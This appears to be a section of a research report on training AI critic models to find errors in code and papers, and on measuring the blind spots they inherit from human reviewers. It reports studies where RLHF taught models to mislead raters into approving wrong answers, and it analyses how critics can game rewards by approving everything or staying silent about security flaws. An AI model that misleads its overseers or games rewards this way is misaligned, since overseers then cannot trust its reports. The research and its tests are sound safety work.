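The researchers also trained separate models to judge whether code contained a planted bug, without naming it. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still named the bug about 54% of the time. Saunders and colleagues had found that a model's judgement of a summary could reflect flaws that its critiques left out. With code, critiques sometimes identified flaws that the judgement missed, so a developer may want to use both.

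### Which errors people plant

The version of CriticGPT trained only by reinforcement learning, without the search, also learned to leave out many types of error that were less common among the planted bugs. In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues compare how often each model named planted bugs with how often raters found its critiques of naturally occurring bugs comprehensive. Relative to ChatGPT, this version did better on planted bugs than on natural ones.

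CriticGPT's critiques of natural bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's, which the researchers attribute to CriticGPT's greater caution and to its using less training compute. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had similar training, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs. Training on planted bugs therefore improved the critic overall but made it neglect some types of error.

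A person had already found a clear problem in every answer in the natural set, so the critic was missing types of error that people can recognise, not just those they overlook. The contractors passed on a blind spot through the examples they created, even though they might have caught the same errors when reviewing. Giving them more time to rate each critique would not have corrected it.

A critic could learn such a habit by adapting to how common each error is in training. Suppose a missing permission check occurs in 1% of the training programs and 10% of real ones, and a warning sign is 20 times as likely to appear when the check is missing as when it is present. By Bayes' rule, about 17% of training programs with the warning sign lack the check, compared with 69% of real ones. If a false alarm lowers the critic's score as much as a correct comment raises it, the critic scores best in training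 by staying silent. It may stay silent after deployment too, even though a comment would then usually be right.

The search partly offsets this caution by making the critic comment on more passages. It improved results on both planted and natural bugs, which suggests that the critic could still detect some of the errors it had learned not to report. The appendix does not list the neglected error types or give recall for each. Some of these errors may have been minor, since the planted bugs were more severe on average than the natural ones.

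Asking contractors to fool an existing critic makes the bugs harder to find, but does not guarantee variety. Contractors can plant only the errors they can think of, and may reuse a type that has fooled the critic before. To get more variety, a developer can set a quota for each error type, based on how often it occurs in real work and how much harm it does, and ask specialists to plant the types that most contractors don't know.

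### Which critiques people rate highly

Ratings affect a critic differently from written critiques. Suppose that adding a comment on a missing permission check raises a critique's score by 1 if the rater recognises the flaw, and lowers it by 1 if the rater considers it a false alarm. If a share *v* of raters recognise the flaw, the comment changes the expected score by

*v* − (1 − *v*) = 2*v* − 1.

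If only 5% of reviewers would mention the missing check unprompted, but 70% would recognise it once a critique pointed it out, the comment gains 0.4 points on average and training pushes the critic towards always making it. If only 40% would recognise it, the comment loses 0.2 points on average and training pushes the critic towards never making it. Training usually also includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which weakens both effects.

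Ratings can therefore remove blind spots caused by reviewers not thinking to look for a flaw, but can deepen those caused by reviewers not understanding it. Many developers in the input validation experiment by Braz and colleagues could not find the vulnerability even after a warning. More would probably have recognised it if a critique had named the exact line, but some might still have dismissed the critique.

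Raters also can't reward a comment the critic never makes. If the critic mentions a flaw 5% of the time, there is a 14% chance that at least one of three sampled critiques will mention it. A rater comparing the three side by side may then notice that the others left it out. But if none of them mentions the flaw and nobody planted it, the critic is unlikely to learn anything about it from the ratings.

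Raters also respond to how a text sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 texts, including summaries and how-to guides, while another group marked specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less. A single overall score can therefore hide mistakes that take effort to check.

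Hosking and colleagues then instructed models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and themselves carefully checked 300 of the outputs for each type of error. Crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors, and did so more when the text was assertive. Texts that sounded more assertive also tended to receive higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, although better texts may simply have seemed more assertive.

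How confident a model sounds is only weakly related to how sure it is. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) used an automatic measure to score how assertive texts sounded. The scores correlated fairly well with people's impressions (0.55) but barely with the model's internal certainty (0.064).

Training on ratings can make this problem worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming tasks. Reinforcement learning from ratings did not make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people approved wrong answers by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming tasks.

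These studies tested answers and other texts, not critiques. A critic trained on human ratings could similarly learn to state false alarms confidently, or to concentrate on flaws that a rater can confirm quickly. Raters might prefer a bolder but less important comment to a careful one, such as a warning that code is unsafe if another program can change a file. Planted bugs give raters a firmer basis for judging critiques, but only for those bugs.

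Feedback on a deployed critic has a similar gap, because people can only react to comments the critic makes. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code after 52.7% of the critic's comments, and that more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. Neither figure measures how many problems the critic missed.

### Which work people review

Almost all the code used to train and test CriticGPT came from the process OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The researchers chose answers that were at least half Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. They acknowledge that the programs were typically short and never spanned multiple files, and that they had not studied bugs spread across many lines. If users rarely ask ChatGPT for a certain kind of program, a critic trained on its answers will have little chance to learn what goes wrong in such programs.

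How developers choose answers for human checking also affects which errors a critic learns to find. Collecting answers that raters criticised gives it more practice on errors people already notice, while rechecking answers they called flawless can reveal errors they missed. McAleese and colleagues found that putting the answers with the highest-scoring critiques first increased the chance of catching a problem and reduced false alarms. But the scores came from a reward model trained on human ratings, so answers whose errors raters don't recognise may be checked last. A developer could reserve part of the checking time for randomly chosen answers.

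### Reviewers of research papers

Developers of critics for research papers have combined human ratings of critiques with other rewards. These critics also learn from other human judgements, such as the scores reviewers gave to papers.

Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the merged reviews in the DeepReview dataset. They then used reinforcement learning. About half the reward came from the review's format and from how close its rating was to the average human score, as measured by

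exp(−(*s* − *ŝ*)² / 2σ²),

where *s* is the human average, *ŝ* is the model's rating and σ controls how quickly the reward falls as they move apart. The other half depended on whether another language model preferred the review to a reference based on human reviews.

Reinforcement learning raised the rank correlation between the model's ratings and human scores from 0.34 to 0.63. A judge model's score for analytical depth also rose, from 3.99 to 4.18 out of 5. When Zeng and colleagues removed the preference reward and kept only those for rating and format, depth was 3.96, no better than after imitation. Many different lists of flaws could justify a rating of 4 out of 10, so rewarding the right rating teaches a critic little about which flaws to name.

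In principle, a critic can earn the preference reward by raising a point that the human reviewers missed, because its review does not have to repeat the human one. But the judge model has to rate that point as valid, and it may have blind spots too.

ProReviewer's imitation stage copied a larger language model, not people. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for agreeing with the average human score, but also for technical depth and for tying criticisms to specific content, both scored by a language model. Fang and colleagues added a penalty for finishing before the model had read all the main sections. This addresses a cause of human blind spots, because a reviewer who stops reading early will keep missing the kinds of errors that tend to appear late in a paper.

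After reinforcement learning, ProReviewer's average quality score rose from 0.19 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the gain came from learning to complete the task, since the share of reviews in a valid format rose from 29% to 99%. Among valid reviews, the average score rose by 0.15. These scores include agreement with human ratings and do not measure recall.

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, skipped imitation training because published reviews contain no record of the literature searches that their model had to learn to make. They also criticise such training for copying human reviewers' biases. But they rewarded the model for producing text similar in meaning to a human review, which they treated as the gold standard. Naming an error that the human reviewer overlooked is unlikely to increase that similarity and may reduce it. The other rewards covered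 format, use of a search tool and accurate citations, and they penalised the model for citing references it had not retrieved.

Su and colleagues had no imitation-trained version of InternReviewer, so they could compare it only with its base model and other models. People preferred its reviews to human ones 85% of the time, compared with 80% for the base model and 90% for GPT-5.2. The clearest gain was in its score for citing papers it had actually retrieved, which rose from −0.82 to 0.86 on a scale from −1 to 1. Citation checks reward a critic for being truthful about its sources, regardless of what human reviewers would have accepted, but they don't measure whether it found the errors in the paper under review.

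In *ActReview*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) matched about 40,000 criticisms from reviews to the authors' replies and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each pair as a statement of the problem and advice on fixing it. After imitation training, they rewarded the model using a separate list of criteria for each criticism. GPT-5.4 drew up each list from a human-written reference, one it had written itself, and samples of the model's output.

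A judge model's overall score for how well the critic identified problems rose from 59.4 after imitation to 69.3 after reinforcement learning, and its score for the critic's advice rose from 62.8 to 73.4. With one fixed list of criteria for every paper, the scores were only 60.7 and 61.0. But reviewers had raised every weakness in the training data, and the test set included only weaknesses that authors could address. The test therefore excluded flaws that no reviewer mentioned and flaws that could not be repaired.

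ActReview can search for less common flaws because the user tells it which type of weakness to look for. When tested on 360 pairs of a paper and a weakness it did not have, it correctly reported nothing 78.3% of the time. At that rate, a user who asked about 20 weaknesses that a paper did not have would get about four false alarms. The list of weakness types came from real reviews, so it would lack any type that reviewers never mention unless someone added it.

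In *REM-CTX*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2026) rewarded the sum of nine measures, including criticism, praise, discussion of methods and word overlap with the paper under review, rather than agreement with any particular human review or score. They gave further rewards for a written reasoning trace and for comments consistent with descriptions of the paper's figures and an assessment of its novelty. The reward still depended on human judgement, since Taechoyotin and Acuna chose the measures and weighted them equally. The models that checked for consistency were also trained on sentences from human reviews.

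REM-CTX had the highest total quality score among the systems tested, on 234 papers. Taechoyotin and Acuna report no version of it trained by imitation, so the effect of replacing imitation is unknown. During training, criticism was the only measure that fell, and it tended to fall as praise and agreement with the novelty assessment rose. Since the reward counted a point of praise as much as a point of criticism, the model could earn a higher total reward while becoming less critical. The measures also reward a review for discussing a topic such as methods, even if it misses what is wrong with them.

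The table summarises what remains of human judgement in each reward and what changed.

| Reviewer | Human judgement in the reward | Change from imitation-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| ReviewRL | Average human score, and a reference based on human reviews | Rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.34 to 0.63 |
| ProReviewer | Average human score | Quality score rose from 0.19 to 0.57, partly because more reviews were valid |
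| InternReviewer | Text of human reviews | No imitation-trained version |
| ActReview | Weaknesses that reviewers raised, and references based on authors' replies | Score for identifying problems rose from 59.4 to 69.3 |
| REM-CTX | Choice and weighting of quality measures | No imitation-trained version reported |

Fang and colleagues' planted-error test gives some evidence about which errors these methods help catch. Each paper contained an error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. DeepReview, trained only by imitation, caught 3% of the errors in findings, 2% of those in results and 9% of those in conclusions. A reimplementation of ReviewRL caught 12%, 16% and 22%, and ProReviewer caught 24%, 29% and 27%. The reimplementation used the same rewards as ProReviewer, so the difference between those two probably comes from how ProReviewer reads a paper and records evidence. Both did better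 than DeepReview even though their reward still included agreement with human scores, but all three missed most errors of every type.

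## Training a critic on outcomes

Outcome-based reinforcement learning can reward a critic for pointing out a flaw that every reviewer has missed. But the critic's training then depends on what the tests cover and on how well another model can act on its comments.

### How CTRL works

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced CTRL, an early method of this kind for code, in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the critic on 18,820 programming competition problems, each with its own tests. The critic and the model that wrote and revised the programs (the reviser) both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

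Before reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the critic on critiques written by a model that had access to the test results. If a program had failed some of its tests, for example, the model received an input, the expected output and the actual output. They discarded critiques that mentioned these hints and trained the critic to produce the remaining ones from the problem and the code alone.

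Reinforcement learning then repeated these steps:

1. The reviser writes four solutions to a problem.
2. The critic writes eight critiques of each solution. Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".
3. The reviser, which doesn't change during training, rewrites the solution once for each critique.
4. A sandbox runs the tests on each rewritten program. The critique earns a reward *R* of 1 if the program passes them all and 0 if it doesn't.
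5. Training makes critiques with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on

*A* = (*R* − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation come from the eight critiques of the same solution. If two of the eight lead to a passing program, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so those two critiques score +1.73 and the other six score −0.58. If only one succeeds, it scores +2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every critique scores 0, and the critic learns nothing from that solution.

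### What reinforcement learning changed

Xie and colleagues tested the critic on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems. All figures in the table are shares of all problems.

| Feedback before revision | Solved | Wrong solutions repaired | Correct solutions spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Critic before any training | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Critic after fine-tuning | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
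| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| Untrained critic that sees the test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |

After fine-tuning, the critic's comments led to more repaired solutions but also more broken ones, and the two effects cancelled out. The fine-tuned critic's comments turned about 38% of the correct solutions (3.03 out of 7.88) into incorrect ones, and reinforcement learning cut that to about 11%.

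Reinforcement learning added 3.4 percentage points, about 2.2 from spoiling fewer correct solutions and 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones. Most of the gain therefore came from fewer harmful comments, but a developer worried about blind spots needs a critic that finds more flaws.

No human reviewer wrote the critiques used for fine-tuning, so the gap between 8.36% and 11.76% shows the effect of the training method, not of imitating people. To measure the effect of human blind spots, Xie and colleagues would have needed another critic, fine-tuned on people's critiques of the same programs.

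The critic also helped a stronger model than the one it trained with. GPT-4o solved 20.6% of the problems alone, 23.0% after one critique and 25.5% after five rounds of critique and revision.

### Rewarding the verdict as well as the revision

A critic rewarded for good final answers can earn that reward by approving everything. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this on maths problems. In its early experiments, the model that answered the questions was right about 66% of the time without help. If that model kept its answers whenever the critic approved, a critic that always approved would earn the reward about 66% of the time without finding a single mistake.

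When the reward depended only on whether the revised answer was right, the critic left too many wrong answers alone. Xi and colleagues then tried a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right one. That critic corrected more mistakes but did not learn to leave right answers alone. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

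They solved this by training the critic in two stages. In the first, it receives a reward when its verdict on the original answer is correct. In the second, it receives 1 for a correct revision plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model.

The table gives the accuracy of the revised answers for critics with 7 billion parameters on three sets of maths problems.

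| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.8% |

On AQuA, the fine-tuned critic did more harm than good. Critique-RL also judged the original answers more accurately, with 85% accuracy on MATH compared with 68% for the fine-tuned critic. It also gave better advice, since it remained ahead when the researchers supplied the correct verdicts and the critic only had to give advice. As with CTRL, a model wrote the critiques used for fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show how much a critic loses by copying people.

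### People as a source of verdicts

*DeepCritic* comes closer to a test of human data, because it trained one critic on human labels and another on automatic ones. Each critic had to find the first wrong step in a maths solution, or report that there was none, and earned a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise.

The human labels came from PRM800K, a dataset of maths solutions in which people had marked steps as right or wrong. To produce labels automatically, the developers cut a solution off after each step and had a model finish it several times. They labelled a step as the first wrong one if every attempt continuing from it failed and more than half of the attempts from each earlier step succeeded.

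The base model averaged 34.1 out of 100 across six test sets, on a score that combines accuracy on faulty and sound solutions. Fine-tuning on 4,500 machine-written critiques raised the average to 54.1. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 63.5 with 14,200 automatically labelled examples, or to 67.1 with 40,700 human-labelled ones.

Human labels therefore did not hold the critic back, but they may not be better than automatic ones, since there were nearly three times as many human labels. The critic trained on automatic labels also depended on human judgement, because both critics were first fine-tuned on the same critiques, and the developers had kept only those whose verdicts matched people's labels.

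The form of the labels probably matters more than who supplied them. A reviewer writing a critique can skip a faulty step, but a reviewer who must mark each step as right or wrong has to consider it. People can still misjudge a step, and so can the automatic method, which counts a faulty step as sound if the model that completes the solution usually corrects the mistake later.

A reward for the verdict alone doesn't check the explanation. Even so, *DeepCritic*'s comments helped a model ten times its size revise its answers, raising its accuracy on one set of maths problems from 77% to 82%. *SWE-Critix* (2026) uses a similar reward to train a critic of coding agents, models that carry out programming tasks in many steps. The critic earns +1 if its yes-or-no verdict matches the test results and −1 if it doesn't. Such labels are easy to produce, but they teach a critic to detect that something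 is wrong without requiring it to name the flaw.

### Comments a critic never tries

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the critiques that a critic writes during training. If critiques are sampled independently in groups of eight, an error type that the critic mentions 5% of the time will appear at least once in 34% of groups, while one that it mentions 0.1% of the time will appear in 0.8%.

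CTRL's training set contained about 75,000 programs, four for each problem. If 1% of them had a certain flaw, a critic that mentioned it 5% of the time would do so in about 250 groups of critiques during one pass through the data. A critic that mentioned it 0.1% of the time would do so in about 6. The comment is rewarded only if the reviser succeeds in acting on it.

Training the critic to imitate reviewers first can make this worse. Suppose 5% of a model's critiques mention a missing permission check before any training, but only 0.1% of reviewers' critiques do. Imitation training pulls the model's rate towards the reviewers' rate, so the comment has almost disappeared by the time reinforcement learning begins. Even if the tests can expose the flaw, the critic keeps its inherited blind spot because it almost never produces the comment that would earn the reward.

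Research on reasoning tasks suggests that this limit exists but has exceptions. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained on checkable rewards stayed within what their base models could already do.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial maths problems so that they could control everything the models had seen. The problems shared the same logic but had different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The researchers varied how often one setting appeared in the initial training, then gave every model the same reinforcement learning, with half of the problems in that setting. When the setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the initial data, reinforcement learning failed to carry the models'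 skills over to it. When it made up 1%, the models improved even on the hardest problems.

These percentages are shares of training data, not how often a model tries something, so 1% is not a threshold for critiques. But the experiment shows that a little prior exposure can be enough. Reinforcement learning also extended the models' abilities most reliably on problems just beyond what they had mastered. A developer could apply this to critics by choosing programs whose flaws the critic misses in a single critique but catches in at least one of many.

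*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) provides some counter-evidence. It tracked 3,795 problems that a model had failed in all of its first eight attempts. By the end of training, the model had solved about 65% of them at least once. But a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt will fail all eight times in 66% of cases, so some of these problems may only have needed more attempts. Training is less likely to reinforce a comment that the critic makes only once in a thousand critiques.

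Larger groups help, but a rare comment may take hundreds of critiques to appear. To have a 50% chance of seeing a comment at least once, a developer needs 14 critiques if the critic makes it 5% of the time and 693 if it makes it 0.1% of the time. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) notes that researchers more often reward a model for varied output, which doesn't guarantee that it will try the rare approaches that matter.

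Telling the critic where to look would reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose an instruction to check permissions raises the mention rate from 0.1% to 10%. The comment would then appear in 57% of groups of eight critiques. The developer could fine-tune the critic on the successful critiques with the instruction removed, much as Xie and colleagues removed the test results, so that it learns to make the comment unprompted. This works only if the developer knows which error types to ask about, which is a reason to measure the reviewers' blind spots first.

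### What tests leave out

A critic trained on test results receives reward only for finding flaws that the tests can expose. In the `/safedir` example, the insecure path check passes any test that uses ordinary file names. If the rest of the program is sound, the program will pass whether or not the critique mentions the check, so the critic receives the same reward either way.

A critic trained on outcomes may earn less reward if it mentions a security hole. Suppose that rewriting the faulty check breaks the program 5% of the time. Critiques that mention the hole then lead to a passing program 95% of the time, compared with 100% for critiques that omit it. Training would gradually teach the critic not to mention such holes.

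Ordinary tests often miss security flaws. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) gave six coding agents 450 tasks drawn from 150 real vulnerabilities, with instructions that never mentioned security. Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of the programs worked, but at most 25.1% were both working and secure. At least 65% of each agent's working programs therefore had a security flaw that the functional tests missed. The share should be lower in everyday code, because the benchmark concentrates on tasks where such flaws are likely. The benchmark also shows that people can write tests for many security flaws, and a developer could add such tests to a critic's reward.

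Readability and design are harder to test. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 patches (proposed code changes) written by models. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they approved only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had accepted.

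Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or failed to solve the problem. The patches came from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and newer agents may do better. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) reports that passing patches can also contain duplicated logic, needless complexity and poor error handling.

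Human code reviewers comment mostly on readability and structure, so a critic trained only on test results could be worse at judging these qualities than one trained to imitate reviewers. A developer can reduce that risk by keeping some human-written critiques in the training data or by adding a separate reward for comments on design.

On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, CTRL's critic raised the share of problems solved from 30.5% to 33.2%, but the share of programs that timed out also rose, from 10.5% to 16.6%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the revised programs were more thorough and took longer to run.

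### Comments the reviser can't use

A correct comment also gets no reward if the reviser can't act on it. A critic might point out that two parts of a program can each wait for the other forever. If the reviser doesn't know how to fix this, the revised program fails and the comment is scored as bad, although a human programmer might have found it valuable.

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) measured how much the reviser matters in writing tasks. When they replaced a small critic with a larger one, a judge model rated the critiques more highly, but the revised texts improved little more than before. When they kept the critiques the same and used a larger reviser, the texts improved considerably more.

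They also trained three critics, each with a different reviser, and used each critic's advice to train the same 8-billion-parameter writer. The writer's score rose by 3.63 points when the critic's reviser had been the writer itself, by 2.75 when it had been a 4-billion-parameter model, and by 2.29 when it had been a 3-billion-parameter model. A critic evidently adapts to the model that uses its comments.

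This adaptation can give the critic a blind spot that comes from the reviser rather than from human reviewers. If a weak reviser never fixes a certain type of error, training doesn't reward the critic for reporting it. A developer who wants critiques for human readers should therefore train with a capable reviser, or add a reward for identifying a planted error whether or not the reviser can fix it.

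### Tasks without tests

Essays, summaries and research papers can't be checked by running tests, so developers have used a judge model to decide whether a critique helped. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), the reviser writes five new versions of a text for each critique. The critique's reward is the share of these versions that the judge prefers to the original, with a tie counting as half.

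The method covers dialogue, summaries, question answering, maths and code. With one 8-billion-parameter critic, GPT-4 preferred the revised text 84.3% of the time after training, up from 75.8% before. Training the same critic instead on the judge's preferences between critiques gave a figure of 72.9%. Comparing the results of critiques seems to give a more useful signal than comparing the critiques themselves. But the judge may still fail to prefer the corrected text if it doesn't recognise the flaw.

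A text can also improve for reasons unrelated to the critique. Kim and colleagues found that a revision without a critique raised the average writing score by 0.97 points, and a revision guided by a critique of a different text raised it by 0.55. They therefore gave the judge the task, the original text, the critique and the revision together, and had it score whether the critique named a real weakness, whether the reviser followed the advice and whether that aspect of the text improved.

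| Reward used to train the critic | Gain in writing score after revision |
|---|---|
| No training, much larger critic | 1.49 |
| Quality of the critique alone | 1.90 |
| Quality of the revision alone | 2.11 |
| Critique and revision judged together | 2.78 |

A second judge model from another company picked the same best critique for 89.5% of prompts, so the rewards were not peculiar to one judge. However, two models can agree because they have the same blind spots.

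None of these rewards directly measures how many of a text's flaws a critique covers. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) addressed this for research papers by building a list of known problems for each of 989 conference submissions. They collected 23,215 comments, 62% from human reviews and the rest from GPT-5.2, added to cover concerns that people might have missed. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each comment was correct and raised a serious doubt about the paper's main claims. The 27% of comments that met both conditions became the reference lists.

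The critic's reward combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of its comments that reward models rate as correct and serious, and recall is the share of the reference list that its comments cover. On 100 test papers, a critic with 4 billion parameters reached a precision of 47.4% and a recall of 51.4%. Versions of the same model trained by other methods, including imitation and rewards based on human reviews, had a recall of 26% to 35%. Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model without this training, had a recall of 73.8% but a precision of 29.3%.

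Removing the reward for coverage raised precision to 65.0% but cut recall to 10.3%, because a critic rewarded only for correctness can make a few safe comments and stop. Removing the check for correctness instead left recall at 53.0% but cut precision to 13.1%.

The critic also improved at code review, although it was trained only on papers. The original model found 8.9% of the problems that human reviewers had raised in a set of pull requests. Fine-tuning on comments about papers reduced this to 1.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 17.0%. Fine-tuning can make a critic worse at reviewing work outside its training subject, and reinforcement learning can more than reverse the loss.

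A fixed list of criteria limits which flaws a critic is rewarded for finding. Ma and colleagues rewarded their critic of papers using a separate list of criteria for each criticism, and they also fixed those lists before reinforcement learning began. If such a critic later starts to find a new kind of flaw, the criteria may not reward it for doing so.

Ryu and colleagues partly address this limit by counting a valid comment towards precision even if it is not on the list. When they treated every unlisted comment as wrong during training, the critic's precision on the test papers dropped from 47.4% to 22.3%. But finding a flaw that both the human reviewers and GPT-5.2 missed still does not raise recall. Planting such flaws in some training papers and adding them to the list would reward the critic for finding them.

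## Testing a critic for inherited blind spots

A developer can test whether a critic has inherited a blind spot by giving work with the same known errors to people from the pool that supplied the training critiques or ratings, to the model just before it was trained on that feedback (the base model), and to the trained critic. If people usually miss a type of error and the trained critic misses it more often than the base model did, the critic probably inherited the blind spot.

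### The procedure

1. Collect errors that someone established without relying on the reviewers, such as failed tests, later bug reports, corrections, retractions and planted errors, including deletions.
2. Label each error by type.
3. Ask several people from the reviewer pool to review the work, without telling them what is wrong with it.
4. Run the base model and the trained critic on the same work, with the same prompt, files and number of attempts.
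5. Include some copies without planted errors, to measure false alarms.
6. Separate the errors that people mostly missed from those they mostly caught, and compare the two models within each group.

Error labels should be narrow, because a broad label can mix easy errors with hard ones. Zubeldia and colleagues graded their planted errors as subtle, clear or blatant. Among general issues in machine learning papers, the more capable systems caught 71% of the subtle errors, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. The subtle group included typos, which were easier to spot than the made-up evidence in the clear group.

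Planting only a few errors in each copy also helps. Zubeldia and colleagues spread 12 errors over three copies of a paper. If all 12 had been in one copy, human reviewers might have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject it, as some BMJ reviewers may have done.

Some models reported far more errors when Zubeldia and colleagues gave them detailed instructions. A tester can therefore run both models twice, first with a general request for a review and then with a question about each error type. If the trained critic finds missing permission checks only when asked about permissions, it can still recognise them but has learned to leave them out of its reviews.

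### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 100 known errors, and human reviewers miss 60 of them. These figures are invented.

| | Missed, of the 60 that people miss | Missed, of the 40 that people catch | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24 (40%) | 11 (27.5%) | 65% |
| Critic after imitation training | 27 (45%) | 3 (7.5%) | 70% |

Training raises overall recall from 65% to 70%, but all of the gain comes from errors that people already catch. The model now misses 45% of the errors that people overlook, up from 40%. A developer who looked only at overall recall would not see this decline and would conclude that training had worked.

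The trained critic is therefore less useful than the base model alongside a human reviewer. People catch 40 errors, and the base model would catch 36 of the remaining 60, for a total of 76. The trained critic would catch only 33 of them, for a total of 73.

The trained critic's results are hard to interpret without the base model's. If the base model had missed 30 of the 60 errors instead of 24, the critic's 27 misses would mean that training had made it slightly better at finding what people overlook.

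A change from 24 to 27 could also be due to chance. If only three errors switched between caught and missed, and each was equally likely to switch in either direction, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. Suppose training really makes the critic stop catching 10% of the errors that people miss and start catching another 5%. A tester would need about 470 errors that people miss to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

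Detecting a severe blind spot in one error type takes far fewer examples. Suppose the base model catches 12 of 20 missing permission checks, and the trained critic catches only two of those 12 and none of the other eight. Ten errors have gone from caught to missed, and none from missed to caught. Chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about once in 500 tests.

### Errors that are hard for everyone

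A critic can miss the same errors as people without having learned from people. In another invented set of 50 hard errors and 50 easy ones, people miss 80% of the hard errors and 20% of the easy ones, and so does a critic that has never seen a human critique. Within each group, their misses are independent.

People miss 50 errors, 40 hard and 10 easy. The critic misses 80% of hard errors and 20% of easy ones, so it misses 34 of these 50 (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10), or 68%. It misses only 16 of the 50 errors that people catch, or 32%. This difference comes entirely from the difficulty of the errors, though it makes the critic seem to share people's blind spots.

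Correcting for chance agreement doesn't solve this. Two of the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested caught 80% and 91% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers, so they would give the same result on about 75% of those errors even if their misses were unrelated. The researchers used a measure of correlation that accounts for each system's catch rate, and found almost no correlation between the two. But in the invented example, the same calculation would give a clear positive correlation, because both reviewers struggle with the hard errors.

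Comparing the critic with its own base model controls for difficulty, since both are tested on the same errors, but it does not rule out every other effect of training. For instance, a critic that learned to write shorter critiques might miss more errors of all types, including the ones people catch. Training a second critic on different reviewers' critiques would help separate the reviewers' influence from such effects.

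### Finding errors without asking the reviewers

For code, a tester can use programs that fail their tests, or versions from just before a bug fix. Finding these errors doesn't depend on what the original reviewers noticed, but it does depend on what tests and users exposed. Users are likely to report a crash soon after it happens, while a security hole may go unnoticed for years.

For research papers, corrections and retractions serve a similar purpose. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a set of errors drawn from withdrawn papers and from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research. The set includes only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged and that a reader could identify from the paper alone. It contains 91 errors in 83 papers; 59 of the errors led to corrections and 32 to retractions.

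Son and colleagues sorted the errors into types after collecting them:

| Error type | Number |
|---|---|
| Equation or proof | 37 |
| Duplicated figure | 27 |
| Inconsistent data | 18 |
| Statistical reporting | 4 |
| Wrong or mislabelled material | 3 |
| Experimental setup | 2 |

The collection at first had too many duplicated figures, so the researchers removed some. It contains few experimental errors, but that doesn't prove such errors are rare, because authors may dispute whether an experiment needed another control, while a reader can show that two images are identical by placing them side by side.

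Recent models do far better on these errors than the ones Son and colleagues tested, the best of which found 21% of the full set. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to the model found 16 (55.2%). Google's tool, which runs the same model but divides a paper into segments and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 26 (89.7%). A tester who gave the trained critic more computation than the base model could therefore mistake the effect of the extra computation for the effect of training.

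Public errors also become less useful for testing critics over time. Son and colleagues chose papers published from 2024 onwards so that the models they tested were less likely to have seen them in training, but a newer model may have been trained on both the paper and its retraction notice.

Expert-marked solutions are another source. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a group of subjects that includes law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Some flaws are mistakes models made unprompted. For others, experts wrote flawed solutions or checked ones models had produced. The annotations mark where each solution goes wrong or describe the error.

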